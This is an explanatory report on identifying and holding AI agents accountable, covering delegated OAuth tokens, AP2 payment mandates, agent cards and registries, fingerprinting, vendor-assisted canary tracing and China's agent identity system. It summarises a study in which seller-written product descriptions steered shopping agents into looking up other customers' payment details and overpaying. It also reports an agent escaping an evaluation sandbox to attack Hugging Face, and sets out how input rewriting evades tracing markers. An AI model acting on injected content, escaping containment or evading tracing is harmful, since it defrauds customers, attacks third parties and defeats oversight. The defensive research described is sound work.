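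The authorisation server signs the whole token. The site therefore relies on the server's statement that the customer delegated to one agent, which delegated to another, and has no signature from any of the three. *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026), an individual IETF proposal from June, would add an ordered list of records, one for each delegation. The server would attest to every record, and the delegating party could add a signed confirmation, which would let the site check that party's consent without relying only on the server.

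Each delegation should also narrow the permissions. If the customer allows a booking of up to €300 and the booking agent lets the search agent look up prices, the search agent must not be able to give a third agent permission to book. Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth handles a single delegation well but that no deployed standard lets a site verify a longer chain of delegations.

This is harder when the agents belong to different companies. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, observes that the existing mechanisms were meant for a few delegations within a single trust domain, where everyone relies on the same authority. If Example Travel's server and the search company's server each issue tokens, the hotel site has to decide whether to accept tokens from both.

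Standards bodies took up the problem in 2026. The IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a draft from July, reports that the OAuth working group's new charter, received in June, explicitly covers agents acting for users. It counts several dozen individual proposals on agent identity or delegation, but says no standard yet defines a portable audit trail showing which agent used whose credential, when, and through which delegations.

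### Identifying the running program

SPIFFE certificates identify which program is running. In the logic, the operator's authority says that $K$ speaks for exampletravel.example/booking-agent. The certificate does not mention a customer, and usually could not, because the program may receive it before any customer has asked for a room. A site that relies on the certificate has to trust that the operator's authority inspected the program correctly.

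Lampson and colleagues combined the program and the user in one name in 1992. In their main example, a workstation called WS ran an operating system called Taos and an accounting program for a user called bwl. A file server could identify the source of a request as

$$\text{WS as Taos as Accounting for bwl}.$$

The owner of a file could then let the accounting program read it for the user bwl but refuse bwl access through another program. Agents today would typically need two credentials to identify both the program and the user, such as a SPIFFE certificate for the program and an OAuth token for the customer. The hotel site must check that both are tied to the same key. Otherwise, a program could present its own certificate with a token issued to another program.

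*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026), a draft from February, proposes a way to use the two together for agents. It applies OAuth and the work of WIMSE, the IETF's working group on identities for running programs, instead of defining new protocols. WIMSE met on 3 June to discuss AI agents, and in July it was still discussing whether to adopt work on the subject. Otsuka and colleagues considered SPIFFE and WIMSE together the only production-ready option in their survey, though only for identity and not for permissions.

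Both credentials together may still not be enough to decide whether the hotel site should accept a particular booking. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) states formally that neither authentication nor delegation implies that a specific request is authorised. For example, a customer may have let an agent book hotels in general, but this hotel costs more than the customer would allow.

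One proposal is for the agent to attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The agent could prove that a booking satisfies the customer's policy while keeping the customer's budget private. The prototype implements only part of this proposal and does not yet tie the proof to the circumstances in which the agent makes the request.

### Signed mandates for payments

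Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) ties a delegation to a purchase by putting the customer's limits in a signed statement called a mandate. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) describes version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026. A checkout mandate shows the seller that the customer authorised the purchase, and a payment mandate shows the companies handling the money that the customer authorised the payment. Either kind can be open, with limits that a later purchase must satisfy, or closed, for one finished purchase.

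If the customer wants Example Travel's agent to book a room overnight, the process would be as follows:

1. *Limits.* The agent prepares an open checkout mandate for two nights in Lisbon and an open payment mandate for up to €300 from a particular card.
2. *Approval.* A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, shows the mandates to the customer, who approves them. The signed mandates include the agent's public key.
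3. *Search.* The customer goes to bed, and the agent finds a room for €180 a night. This is over the limit, so it keeps looking and finds one for €140.
4. *Offer.* The hotel site signs the details of the booking, including the total price of €280.
5. *Closed mandates.* The agent prepares a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate and signs them with its private key. Both contain a hash of the hotel's signed offer, and each refers to the open mandate it is based on.
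6. *Checks.* The hotel site checks the checkout mandates. The credential provider, such as the customer's digital wallet, checks the payment mandates and issues a payment credential for this purchase.

In the logic, the open mandates are the customer's authorisation for a particular key to make certain requests. A thief who copies them can't use them without the agent's private key. No one can attach the closed payment mandate to a different booking, because the hash would not match. An open mandate can support several purchases only if its terms allow this and the purchases stay within any overall limit.

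If the customer is present, the agent skips the open mandates and the customer approves the finished booking on the trusted surface. The hotel site receives a closed checkout mandate in both of AP2's modes.

A customer can approve a mandate without signing it. Aviv and colleagues explain that AP2 allows the signature to come from either the user's credential or a key held by a trusted agent provider. AP2's *Glossary* defines the agent provider as the company that supplies the agent to the user. If Example Travel were the provider and signed the mandate itself, the hotel site would have Example Travel's report of the customer's approval, in a more precise format. The site could rely on that report only if it already trusted the company to report what customers had approved. Even with a signature from the customer's own credential, the site has to trust that the screen showed the customer the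 right terms.

AP2 is at an early stage. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment to study, so they built their own test system. Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, for use in a new specification for purchases by agents. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) dates the announcement to 28 April and reports that Mastercard contributed its own framework, Verifiable Intent.

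Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol of October 2025, the agent signs its requests to a seller, and the seller relies on Visa's approval of the agent and its key. The signature identifies the agent but is not a mandate from the customer. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the FIDO payments group, although the FIDO Alliance names only Google and Mastercard as contributors of the group's starting material.

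The systems differ in whose signature the hotel site receives and whose word it has to take:

| System | Who signs | Whom it names | Whose key it ties in | Whom the site must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token with DPoP or mutual TLS | The authorisation server signs the token; the app proves possession of its key | The customer and the app | The app's | The authorisation server |
| OAuth token with an actor field | The authorisation server | The customer, the current agent and sometimes earlier ones | None, unless combined with DPoP or mutual TLS | The authorisation server |
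| SPIFFE certificate | The operator's authority | The running program | The program's | The operator's authority |
| AP2, customer present | The customer or the agent provider | The customer, directly or through the provider | The signer's | The issuer of the customer's credential or the agent provider, and the trusted surface |
| AP2, customer absent | The same for open mandates; the agent for closed ones | The customer as above, and the agent | The agent's | The same |
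| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent | The agent | The agent's | Visa |

### Valid mandates for unwanted purchases

An agent with a genuine mandate can still make a purchase its customer doesn't want, because the agent reads text that other people wrote. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested this with AP2 shopping agents. The customer and the agent's software were honest, but a dishonest seller controlled the product descriptions. The researchers used the descriptions to mislead the agents in three ways:

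| Effect on the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| It looked up another customer's payment details | 90% |
| It put together an order that differed from what the customer had seen | 56% |
| It chose a more expensive product because of a false factual claim | 73.3% |

These rates are for the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use by default. The false claims also worked on all seventeen Google models in the study, but they worked only 1.2% of the time on a model from another vendor. Susceptibility therefore depends on the model, which the hotel site can't identify from a mandate.

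False claims are hard to guard against because they contain no instruction that a model could learn to refuse. A hotel's page might falsely state that its cheaper rooms are closed for repairs, and a sensible agent would then book a more expensive one. Every signature on the booking would be correct, and the room would match the hotel's offer. In the logic, the agent acting for the customer says "book this room", which only means that the hotel site may proceed as though this were so, even if the customer is asleep and would have chosen differently.

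AP2's security document, as quoted by Louck and colleagues, states that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and that developers must regard every agent as a potential attacker. The protocol relies on the limits in the mandate to contain the damage from such manipulation. If the customer has authorised two nights in Lisbon for at most €300, a false claim might push the agent from a €200 booking to a €290 one, but not to a €900 suite or a twenty-night stay.

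This is a good reply if someone sets the limits. Louck and colleagues found that the sample agent for customers who are present created mandates without any, and that AP2's software treated an empty list of limits as satisfied. The sample agent for absent customers did set a price range and a list of permitted sellers. Limits also can't prevent an agent from looking up another customer's payment details, because the lookup happens before there is an order to check.

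The researchers added checks that tie each lookup of payment details to the current customer's session and compare the order with the products on display. These blocked the first two kinds of attack without rejecting any legitimate orders. An order based on a false claim looks normal, so the system can only ask the customer to confirm spending they have not already authorised. It doesn't need to ask if the order is within a budget the customer has set, so a misleading claim can still cost the customer the rest of that budget.

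A narrower mandate limits the possible loss. The customer could name the hotel, room type and exact price, but would then have to do most of the searching they wanted the agent to do. Approving the finished booking personally would also leave the customer with work they wanted to delegate, and they may believe the same false claim about repairs that misled the agent.

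## Tracing a signed request to an accountable person or company

Suppose an agent has booked twenty nights in Lisbon under a signature that verifies against a key published at exampletravel.example, and no guest has arrived. The hotel site's staff can refuse further bookings if they know only the domain or the key, but they need a monitored contact address to ask what happened. To recover the price of the room, they need a person or company that a court can order to pay. The signature and the key directory supply the domain, which is enough to block bookings but not to get an explanation or recover the money.

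### Signature agent cards

A signature agent card, the file in which a sender describes itself, can supply a contact. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, define its fields in a draft dated 27 October. Example Travel's card might look like this:

```
{
  "client_id": "https://exampletravel.example/agent",
  "client_name": "Example Travel Booking Agent",
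  "contacts": ["mailto:agents@exampletravel.example"],
  "jwks_uri": "https://exampletravel.example/.well-known/
               http-message-signatures-directory",
  "web_bot_auth": {
    "trigger": "fetcher",
    "purpose": "hotel booking",
    "rfc9309-compliance": true,
    "rate-expectation": "avg=1rps;max=5rps"
  }
}
```

The first field is the card's own address, and "jwks_uri" is the address of the key directory. "Fetcher" means that a user starts each request, as opposed to "crawler" for autonomous scanning. The next-to-last field is a promise to obey robots.txt. The full set of fields falls into five groups:

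| Group | Fields |
|---|---|
| Identity and contact | The card's address, a display name, a web page about the agent, a logo, contact addresses |
| Keys | A link to a key file, or the keys themselves, but never both |
| Behaviour | What starts a request, the purpose of collecting data, the content sought, whether the agent obeys robots.txt |
| Traffic | The expected request rate, how a site can slow the agent down, the pages it usually visits |
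| Recognition | The browser name it states, its name in robots.txt, a list of its IP addresses |

Almost all of these fields are optional, including the contact addresses. There is no field for a registered company name, a company number or a country.

A site that fetches a card must reject redirects and check that the address in the card matches the one it fetched, character for character. It should also ignore any key in the linked file that lacks a valid proof of possession. Guerreiro and colleagues are stricter here than Web Bot Auth because a card attaches a description to a key, and they want the key holder to vouch for that description.

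These checks establish that the card came from whoever controls the address. The draft warns that this does not show the operator is honest, and forbids sites from treating the card's stated purpose, robots.txt promise or expected request rate as verified behaviour. The fraudster with the hyphenated domain can copy Example Travel's card, logo included, and change only the addresses, so that complaints go to the fraudster. The hotel site can check some claims, such as the request rate, against its own logs, but it can't see what a sender does with the data afterwards.

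A sender could also point to its card in the Signature-Agent header, but this requires a label that the current Web Bot Auth draft tells sites to ignore. So for now, a site has to get the card's address from a registry or directly from the sender.

### Curated registries

The same draft defines a registry as a text file with one entry per line. An entry can be the address of a card, the address of a key directory, or a whole card written into the line. The registry's operator should sign the file so that sites can tell who compiled it.

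That signature doesn't show why a sender is on the list. The format has no place to record what the curator checked or when, except in free-text comments, which software skips. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that malicious actors may list properties that aren't theirs. A card written into the list is the weakest kind of entry, because the site has no address to fetch and must rely on the curator's word for whose card it is.

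A curated registry therefore adds the curator's judgement, which may be very useful or of no use. A trade association of travel agents that listed only paid-up members, for example, would know their addresses and could expel one for misconduct. Cloudflare's directory of verified bots adds the direct and intermediary labels. A registry that checked companies before listing them would do the same job as an authority that issues organisation-validated certificates, though the draft sets no standard for the check.

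### Domain names, directories and company records

The three kinds of evidence support different actions:

| Evidence | What somebody has checked | What the hotel site can do with it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | Control of a website or its DNS records at one time | Recognise a sender, limit its requests or block it | A fraudster registers a similar name, or abandons a blocked one |
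| Entry in a vetted directory | Whatever the curator's policy requires | Contact the sender, or complain to the curator | The curator may have checked a platform but not its customers |
| Company record tied to the key | That the company exists and that the key holder acts for it | Send an invoice or start a lawsuit | The company may be an empty shell |

Company registers are largely public, so a company is easy to look up, but anyone can also copy Example Travel Ltd's number into a form. Somebody has to check that the key belongs to the registered company, for instance by posting a code to its registered address and asking for the code to be signed with that key.

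In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe the national identity system that China has built for AI agents. It verifies organisations against the data service of the state body that registers them, and private individuals through a police service. They also observe that a trace can lead to a specific legal person who is not the one responsible. A fraudster might pay somebody with no money to register the agent, and a judgment against that person would recover nothing.

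The domain name is probably enough for a hotel that takes payment in advance, but a hotel that lets Example Travel book on credit should have the company record.

### Shared accounts and records inside a company

When the hotel's complaint reaches Example Travel Ltd, the company has to work out which agent made the booking, on which task, and for which customer. Reid and colleagues divide deployments of agents into three tiers by the governance the agents share. In the first, singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system alone. Example Travel's internal records belong to this tier, so the company can fix them without anyone else's agreement, and no outsider can fix them for it.

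Shared accounts make tracing hard. Suppose the company runs twelve agents that sign with one key and reach the model vendor through one API key. The hotel can supply the time, the key identifier and the signature, but these don't show which of the twelve agents sent the request. The Chinese system has the same weakness on a smaller scale. According to He and colleagues, helper agents that an agent starts can use its key pair, in which case a trace identifies only the group.

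Separate keys solve part of the problem. The directory at exampletravel.example can list twelve keys, and the hotel site will still attribute every request to the same domain. But one agent may handle hundreds of customers in a day, so the company also needs a record of each task, containing:

- the customer or employee who asked, and the exact instruction
- the agent and model versions, and any helper agents
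- the spending limits in force, and who approved any exception
- the text that the agent signed, the signature, and the site's reply

The signed text is easy to overlook when keeping records, and a signing service's log may omit it, as AWS's does. If the company has kept the text and the signature, it can match the hotel's copy to a single task. A valid signature that matches no task suggests a stolen key. If the company's records show one request and the hotel received two with the same signature, somebody probably replayed the request.

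These records are still the company's own account, and an employee could alter them. The hotel's copy is a check on the request but not on what the customer typed.

In the second tier, federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules. A booking marketplace, for example, could require its members to keep task records for two years and answer complaints within a week. The third tier, open environments, has no central authority to impose such rules. There, a hotel site that takes bookings from strangers depends on each company's own practices and on what a court can order that company to disclose.

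### What fingerprinting identifies

Many agents don't sign their requests. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Vekaria and Shafiq, 2026) gives OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern as examples. A site can still try to recognise such an agent by its fingerprint, the combination of technical properties and behaviour it shows when it visits.

Wang and colleagues had seven agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a test website. Small details distinguished the agents from the students. Every agent's pointer jumped straight from one click to the next. ChatGPT's agent pasted text with the Windows shortcut Ctrl+V even when its browser reported running on a Mac.

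Kang, Sheffey and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, added network features, such as the timing of requests and the order in which the browser offers encryption methods. In 89% of its requests, Browser Use sent header combinations that no real browser would produce. Fayolle, Bouhenniche and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, used only technical properties, without typing or mouse movements.

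| Study | Agents | Other visitors | Weakest type of feature alone | All features together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Atlas, ChatGPT agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use, Skyvern | 56 students | Browser properties: F1 of 0.82 | F1 of 1.00 |
| Kang and colleagues | AutoGen, Browser Use, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Skyvern | 30 people, 3 ordinary crawlers | Encryption settings: 76.7% accuracy | 100% accuracy |
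| Fayolle and colleagues | OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, Browser Use, ChatGPT agent, Skyvern | The researchers' own browsing, automation tools | Encryption settings: 45.4% accuracy | 99.3% accuracy |

F1 is a score that combines missed detections and false ones, with 1 as the best possible result.

These near-perfect scores come from controlled tests that used the same agents and website as the training data. When Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, the F1 score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 with behaviour alone, but stayed above 0.93 with browser properties added. The classifier's only possible outputs are the products it was trained on, so it cannot identify a new agent.

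Kang and colleagues' method needed time to gather evidence, and its F1 score after three requests was only a little above 0.6. They didn't test whether the fingerprints survive software updates. Their human participants all used the researchers' laptop, which made the human network features unusually uniform. Fayolle and colleagues found that network features were less effective at telling apart agents running on a user's own computer than those in the cloud, and that some "stealth" modes made agents easier to detect because the disguises were inconsistent.

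All three studies identify the product but not its owner. A correct classifier labels the program "Browser Use" whether it belongs to Example Travel, Other Travel or a criminal. An agent may hide its owner better than ordinary browsing would. Kang and colleagues cite earlier research that recognised individual people among 100,000 by their browsing habits and browser properties, with an F1 score of 0.869. When an agent does the typing and clicking, the habits visible to the site are the agent's. An agent on the owner's computer uses the owner's internet address and sometimes the owner's cookies. These might identify a returning device, but none of the three studies tested this.

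Knowing the product at least suggests which company to ask. It could also expose a stolen signing key. Wang et al. and Fayolle et al. both found that ChatGPT agent's browser reported 13 processor cores and a 1280 by 960 pixel screen. A request signed as ChatGPT from a browser with quite different properties would have been worth investigating. OpenAI has since replaced that product, so a site would need new measurements.

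### Asking the model vendor for the account

The model vendor can often connect an unsigned agent with an account, because most capable agents send everything they read to a hosted model. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evidence is split between the vendor and the affected site. The vendor has logs that connect each session to an account, but it doesn't see what happened at the site. The site sees what the agent did, but doesn't know which vendor to ask or which session to ask about.

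They illustrate this with a 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI agent escaped the isolated environment of an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face's systems. By their account, Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and began to reconstruct the agent's actions, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalous activity in its evaluation. The source became clear only when the two investigations connected. Hugging Face could stop the attack without knowing whose agent it was, but it had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the traffic and ask it to intervene. Web Bot Auth would not have filled this gap, since signing is voluntary.

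#### The protocol

Suppose an unsigned agent keeps reserving rooms at the hotel site and cancelling them, so that real guests find the hotel full. The hotel reports this to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, which then does the following:

1. *Plant a marker.* The body puts a distinctive signal, called a canary, in something the agent will read. It could be a random reference code in a cancellation message.
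2. *Note the time.* It records when the agent read the message and sets a narrow window around that moment.
3. *Ask the vendors.* It sends the marker and the window to each participating model vendor.
4. *Search the logs.* Each vendor searches the sessions active in that window and produces a ranked list of matches. It can warn or suspend an account itself, or return the result for investigation.

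If the agent doesn't accept messages, the body has to place the marker where it expects the agent to go next. If the body guesses wrong, the agent never reads the marker, but the mistake doesn't implicate anyone else.

A random code works well if the owner isn't trying to hide. An owner who is can run a program that rewrites all incoming text before the model sees it, which destroys the code. For these cases, Chocron and colleagues use properties of the content that survive rewriting, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a page. Many sessions share any one property, so the body plants a secret combination. Let $K$ be the set of $k$ planted properties, chosen from a list of $n$, and let $F$ be the set that the vendor's classifier finds in a session. The session matches if

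$$|F \cap K| \geq m,$$

where $m$ is a threshold. With $n = 30$ and $k = 5$, there are 142,506 possible combinations.

#### The threat model

The attacker in this model knows the protocol, the full list of properties and the values of $k$ and $m$, but not the chosen set. It can delete, translate or summarise anything before the model receives it, but it can't change the vendor's logs or see the request. With $n = 30$ and $m = 3$, an attacker must remove at least 28 of the 30 properties from everything the agent reads to be certain of escaping. Chocron and colleagues choose properties that the agent needs for its task, so that removing them makes the agent less useful.

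The protocol also depends on the vendor being honest and keeping logs of inputs and accounts for some time. An attacker who runs a model on their own machines avoids the protocol.

#### The results

In the tests with random codes, the researchers recovered every code they planted in a conversation or a server response, provided that it reached the model. The table shows the results for combinations of five properties:

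| Material | Found, no evasion | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages ($m = 4$) | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations ($m = 3$) | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises ($m = 4$) | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting, in which the attacker looks for every property on the list and replaces it, almost defeats the method in conversations when five properties are planted, cutting detection to 19.2%. With nine properties, the vendor still found 84.7% of marked conversations. In that test, rewriting also made the messages more than twice as long and lost 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers, which would make an agent much less useful for tasks such as booking hotels. The researchers didn't measure these effects for the five-property attack, so it is unclear how much an attacker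 would sacrifice to reduce detection to 19.2%.

An attacker can also discard any input that contains at least $m$ properties from the list. This prevents a match, but the properties are ordinary, so at the strict settings tested it would have discarded 84.0% of unmarked conversations and 45.9% of unmarked web pages.

False matches are a serious problem even at low rates. If a vendor has 100,000 conversations active in the window, a 1.5% rate produces about 1,500 innocent matches. A stricter setting with nine properties lowers the rate to 0.20%, or about 200 innocent matches, and finds 79.0% of the marked conversations. Because the matches are only suspects, the vendor would need a second round of markers or other evidence before suspending anyone. Chocron and colleagues call for a review before any action.

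The tests used synthetic conversations, archived web pages and fifteen custom hacking exercises, not a vendor's real logs. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

#### From the account to a person

A successful search ends at an account with the model vendor. Chocron and colleagues assume that this account belongs to the operator, meaning the party that both builds and deploys the agent. In the Lisbon booking, the developer may hold one account for all the travel companies that use its product. The trace would then lead to the developer, which would need its own task records to continue it. If a thief is using a stolen API key, the account belongs to the victim.

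If a hosting platform signed the request, the hotel site can skip this search and ask the platform which customer sent it.

### Split-knowledge identity in China

Another approach is to verify a person's identity in advance and keep it from everyone the agent deals with. The Chinese system does this with a method that He and colleagues call split-knowledge binding. They are from organisations involved in the system. They wrote before its public launch, which they expected in the third quarter of 2026, so they describe a design and report no data from its use.

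Suppose a traveller runs a personal agent on a laptop:

1. *Identity check.* The Ministry of Public Security's identity service verifies the traveller, including by face. It sends a reference number, but no name, to the State Information Center, a public institution under the national planning agency.
2. *Linking.* The Center registers the agent's public key and issues a credential stating that a verified person stands behind it.
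3. *Use.* When a service requires it, the agent presents a proof based on the credential. The service verifies the proof and keeps a record, but doesn't receive the name or the reference number.
4. *Tracing.* A legal authority orders the Center to hand over the reference number for a particular agent. It then orders the ministry to turn the number into a name.

The linking step includes protections against registering a key that isn't the agent's own, which would make the traveller answerable for somebody else's agent. After the four steps, the parties hold the following information:

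| Party | The agent | The reference number | The person's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel site | Yes | No | No |
| State Information Center | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ministry's identity service | No | Yes | Yes |
| Legal authority after both orders | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A dishonest employee or a data breach at either agency exposes only half of the connection. But the barrier between the halves is organisational, and He and colleagues say that no technical measure stops a state that compels both agencies to disclose their halves, even in bulk. Each agency can log its own step, but no single body can combine the logs to audit a whole trace. The system doesn't notify the person being traced.

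The Center can also see which agents share a reference number, so it can build a profile of one unnamed person's agents. Services can follow an agent from one call to the next by its public identifier. The designers concede that abuse would be harder under a cryptographic scheme that required several parties to cooperate to compute a person's name. They chose the weaker design because the ministry's service already returned reference numbers, and a cryptographic scheme would have required rebuilding that service.

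Registration was voluntary under the law at the time of writing. A service can turn away agents without a credential, but the system can't trace an unregistered agent that attacks without asking for admission. Chocron and colleagues' protocol is designed for such an agent, as long as it uses a hosted model.

### Weighing accountability against privacy

He et al. argue that an injured party can obtain a legal remedy only if someone can reliably trace the harmful act to a specific legal person. Monitoring an agent doesn't identify whom to sue, a bad reputation doesn't compensate the injured party, and preventive controls sometimes fail. On this view, the owner of an agent that nobody can ever trace is immune from liability.

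The privacy objection is that identification affects everyone, while only a few agents cause harm. Like an individual signing key, a name would let sites combine their records of one person. He and his colleagues accept this objection with regard to businesses, so their system hides names from businesses. The objection remains serious with regard to the state. They write that people whose main threat is the state should keep control of their own identity, and that nobody should deploy a system like theirs where courts can't restrain the authority doing the tracing.

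Vendor-assisted tracing needs no advance registration, but it has its own privacy problems. The vendor must keep a searchable record of what its customers' agents read, and each search examines the sessions of people who have done nothing wrong. The method also works on any text, so an official could plant a marker in a banned newspaper article and ask the vendor whose agents had read it. Chocron and colleagues restrict requests to authorised parties with a legitimate basis, and have the vendor log and cap the requests. These limits protect the article's readers only if the law where the vendor operates doesn't treat the official's request as legitimate.

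Hiding names also makes it harder for victims to recover their losses. Under the Chinese scheme, a hotel that loses €280 to an anonymous agent can't find out who owns it without starting a legal process, which may cost more than the room. The hotel can avoid much of this problem by taking payment in advance, or by accepting agents only from platforms that agree to cover their customers' debts. The argument by He and colleagues is therefore overstated for ordinary purchases, where a deposit or a solvent platform can cover the loss without revealing the owner's name. It is much more convincing for an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, where the victim had no contract with anyone and no deposit to keep.

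Companies also have a weaker claim to anonymity than private people because, as He and colleagues point out, company identities are already largely public. If Example Travel Ltd's agent books twenty nights on credit, the hotel site can reasonably insist on knowing the company's name, and can sue the company if it doesn't pay. If a private traveller's own agent makes the same booking, the hotel can take a deposit and let the platform or an identity service hold the traveller's name unless a court orders its disclosure.
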